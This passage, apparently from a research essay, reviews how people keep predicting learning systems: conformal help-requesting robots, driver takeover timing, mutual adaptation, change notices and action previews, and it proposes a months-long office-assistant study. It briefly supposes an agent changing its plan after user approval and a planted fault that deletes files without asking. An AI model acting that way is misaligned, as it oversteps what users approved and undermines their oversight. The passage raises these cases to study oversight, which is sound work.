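A home robot that makes 20 such decisions a day would take more than a year to reach 10,000. The guarantee also doesn't control which decisions go wrong. If one decision in ten involves medicine, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still have an average error rate of 10%.

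In practice the rule can do much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much share prices would fluctuate. Its coverage, measured over two-year periods, stayed close to 90%, including for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed. They had a stronger result for shorter periods, but it required the prediction model to stay unchanged, so it would not apply to a system that keeps learning. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes that condition, though its bounds give error rates only if the rates change smoothly with the threshold.

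Forcing the long-run error rate closer to its target can make single decisions less reliable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove where this loss of reliability begins. Even a perfectly set threshold with a 10% error rate will not produce exactly 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions. Chance alone typically moves the count by about √(0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000) = 30. If a rule allows a deviation of only five, the system has to become too cautious after a run of bad luck and too bold after a run of good luck. Gui and colleagues show that a method can avoid this loss if the permitted deviation in the average error rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of decisions.

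Another difficulty is that a robot learning from people often gets no feedback on whether it made an error. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) handles this by giving rare feedback more weight, so if a person responds one time in five, each response counts five times. With its method, ConformalDAgger, the robot predicts what its teacher would do, keeps a range of plausible movements around that prediction, and requests help when the range becomes too wide. It retrains on that help between rounds.

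In a simulation, the robot carried a cup to the place its teacher preferred, and in one round the teacher began to prefer a different place. Before the change, the teacher stepped in about 20% of the time, which was the rate of unprompted help built into the simulation. In the round with the change, the teacher stepped in about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for a method that measured disagreement between several models. The robot that asked for help more often also learned the new goal faster. In a test with a real arm wiping a whiteboard, the robot asked for help more often when the teacher switched from straight strokes to zigzags. The researchers note that their guarantee applies over the long run, whereas robots are used for a limited time.

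A moving threshold is one more thing for the user to learn. Someone used to the robot asking about ambiguous bowls may assume it is sure when it doesn't ask, but it may have stopped asking only because a run of successes raised α.

### Handing control back to a driver

A kitchen robot can usually wait for an answer, but a car keeps moving while its driver responds. Seven seconds is a common warning time in research on conditionally automated cars, whose drivers may do other things but have to take over on request. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 194 metres in that time.

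Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these requests. In one earlier analysis of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the request to begin deliberately steering or braking, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most distributions had a long tail of slow drivers, so a warning time based on the average would be too short for some people. Reports from four manufacturers gave an average of only 1.14 seconds in real vehicles, so simulator results may not apply directly to the road.

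Drivers also take longer to respond when they have more warning. In one experiment, their average response took 2.07 seconds with a three-second warning, 2.98 with seven seconds and 3.47 with eleven. Hurried responses can be poor, and earlier researchers found that drivers had little awareness of their surroundings after a seven-second warning. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warnings left an average of six seconds after the driver had responded.

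The type of hazard may affect how a driver takes over more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people take over driving in a simulator when they met either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle. Before the takeover request, participants had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory exercise. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than crashed vehicles did, while the conversation and memory exercise had smaller effects on how people controlled the car. A camera that detects only distraction would miss much of what makes a takeover difficult.

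Most cars with driving assistance today require constant supervision, and drivers often take over without any request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 such takeovers from 364 drivers on real roads. They studied 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off. A study that measures takeovers only from the switch-off would therefore miss the beginning of many of them.

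The danger of a collision often rose briefly after the system switched off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead at the switch-off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to a collision, calculated from the current closing speed, was lower in the next five seconds than in the five before. When drivers braked, this time reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average. Taking over may not have caused the increase in danger, because the gap was already shrinking and braking takes time to work. Even so, a car should not stop checking for collisions the moment the driver takes control.

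Wang and Zhou also built a model of how people brake and compared it with what the assisted car did. Takeovers were more likely when the car ahead grew larger in view faster than the model predicted. Drivers may therefore take over when the system doesn't drive as a person would. If so, an update that makes a car brake later could cause more takeovers even if the new timing is safe.

### When people and machines adjust to each other

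People change their expectations of a system as they use it, and a learning system also changes in response to them. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), drivers of partly automated cars described how their expectations changed. One began very cautiously and chose more aggressive settings as the software became familiar. Another selected a lane-changing mode called "Mad Max". The names of such modes did not make the software's aims clear, so drivers had to learn what the modes did by trial and error.

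Adjustment on both sides can help or get in the way. Suppose a robot hands a mechanic a tool, but the mechanic reaches 20 cm to one side of where the robot holds it. After each handover, each of them moves some share of the gap towards where the other was. If the mechanic corrects a share k and the robot a share m, the new gap is

new gap = (1 − k − m) × old gap

| Mechanic corrects | Robot corrects | Gap after one handover | After two | After three |
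|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 14 cm | 9.8 cm | 6.9 cm |
| 30% | 30% | 8 cm | 3.2 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 90% | 90% | 16 cm, other side | 12.8 cm | 10.2 cm, other side |
| 100% | 100% | 20 cm, other side | 20 cm | 20 cm, other side |

If a person and a robot each move part of the way towards the other's last handover position, they meet sooner than if the robot stayed fixed. If both move all the way, they swap positions every time and never meet. This example is simplified, but it shows why faster learning does not always make a robot easier to predict. The robot could learn more slowly, or stay the same for a few handovers while the person adapts.

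How clearly a robot signals its next action may also affect what it learns. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier research found that legible movement can draw more informative feedback from people, but its detailed effects on their corrections remain largely unexplored. If a person misjudges where a learning robot is reaching and corrects a mistake it was not going to make, the robot could adopt the correction and become harder to predict next time.

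### Change notices and previews

Some users already run their own tests after an update. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla owners, one driver described trying each new version of the company's driving software on the same stretches of road. If it repeatedly did something bad in one place, the driver stopped using it there until the next update. Another saw no point in driving the same area between updates, because "without another update, it pretty much acts the same way."

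This strategy works only if the software stays the same between announced versions. If a car learned every night, its owner would have to repeat the test drive every morning. The developer could send a notice whenever a change was large enough to matter, but someone would first have to detect the change and describe it in terms useful to the driver. "The car now moves into gaps about a second shorter than before" would help a driver know what to watch for more than "Improved lane changes" would. Drivers would probably not read hundreds of such notices a year, so the developer might send them only for changes to behaviour that users rely on.

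A system can preview its next action before taking it. A coding agent can list the files it is about to delete, and a car can display the path it plans to take. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) discusses displays for silent failures, in which a driving system goes wrong without warning. It cites an experiment that projected the car's planned path onto the windscreen. If the path runs through a pedestrian the car has not detected, the driver may see the error before the car reaches the pedestrian.

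An advantage of previews for learning systems is that they stay current after every update, because the version in use produces them. But they serve a narrower purpose than a mental model. A list of planned deletions, for example, does not help a programmer decide which job to give the agent the next day. A preview also gives no protection if the user approves it without reading it, or if the agent changes its plan after approval.

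### An experiment lasting months

None of the studies described here tests whether people can keep predicting a system that keeps learning while they interact with it. The robots in the legibility videos did not learn. The simulator study in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) gave each driver nine takeovers, too few to show how expectations develop over months. ConformalDAgger learned from a person, but its developers measured how well the robot predicted the teacher rather than the reverse, and the teacher's change of mind was planned in advance. The Tesla owners used many versions of their software, but the interviews did not check whether the owners could predict what it would do.

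A software assistant would suit such a test because researchers can copy it easily. They could give one to each of 300 office workers for 12 weeks. A hundred workers would get a frozen assistant, another hundred would get one that learns from their work, and the rest would get the same learning assistant with change notices and previews. Once a week, participants would read 20 short task descriptions and predict, without seeing a preview, whether their assistant would succeed, make a mistake or stop to ask. The researchers would then run the tasks on a copy of each participant's assistant and delete the copy. Half the tasks would be the same every week and the rest would be new.

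The score would need a baseline, because an assistant that succeeds at nearly everything is easy to predict. The researchers could compare each participant with someone who always answers "succeed" and with a participant who has used a different copy. If people predicted their own assistant no better than someone who had used a different copy, their weeks of experience would have taught them nothing specific about it.

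A hundred people per group should be enough to detect a moderate difference. Suppose people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and 20 questions add about 10 points of chance variation. The standard error of the difference between two groups in any one week would be

√(10² + 10²) × √(2/100) = 2 points

so a real difference of five points would usually show up.

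Weekly questions might miss the rare change that does the most harm, so in week ten the researchers could give every assistant the same fault, such as deleting files without asking, while keeping backups of everything. They would count how many deletions happened before each person noticed. The frozen group might notice first, because nothing else about their assistant would have changed.
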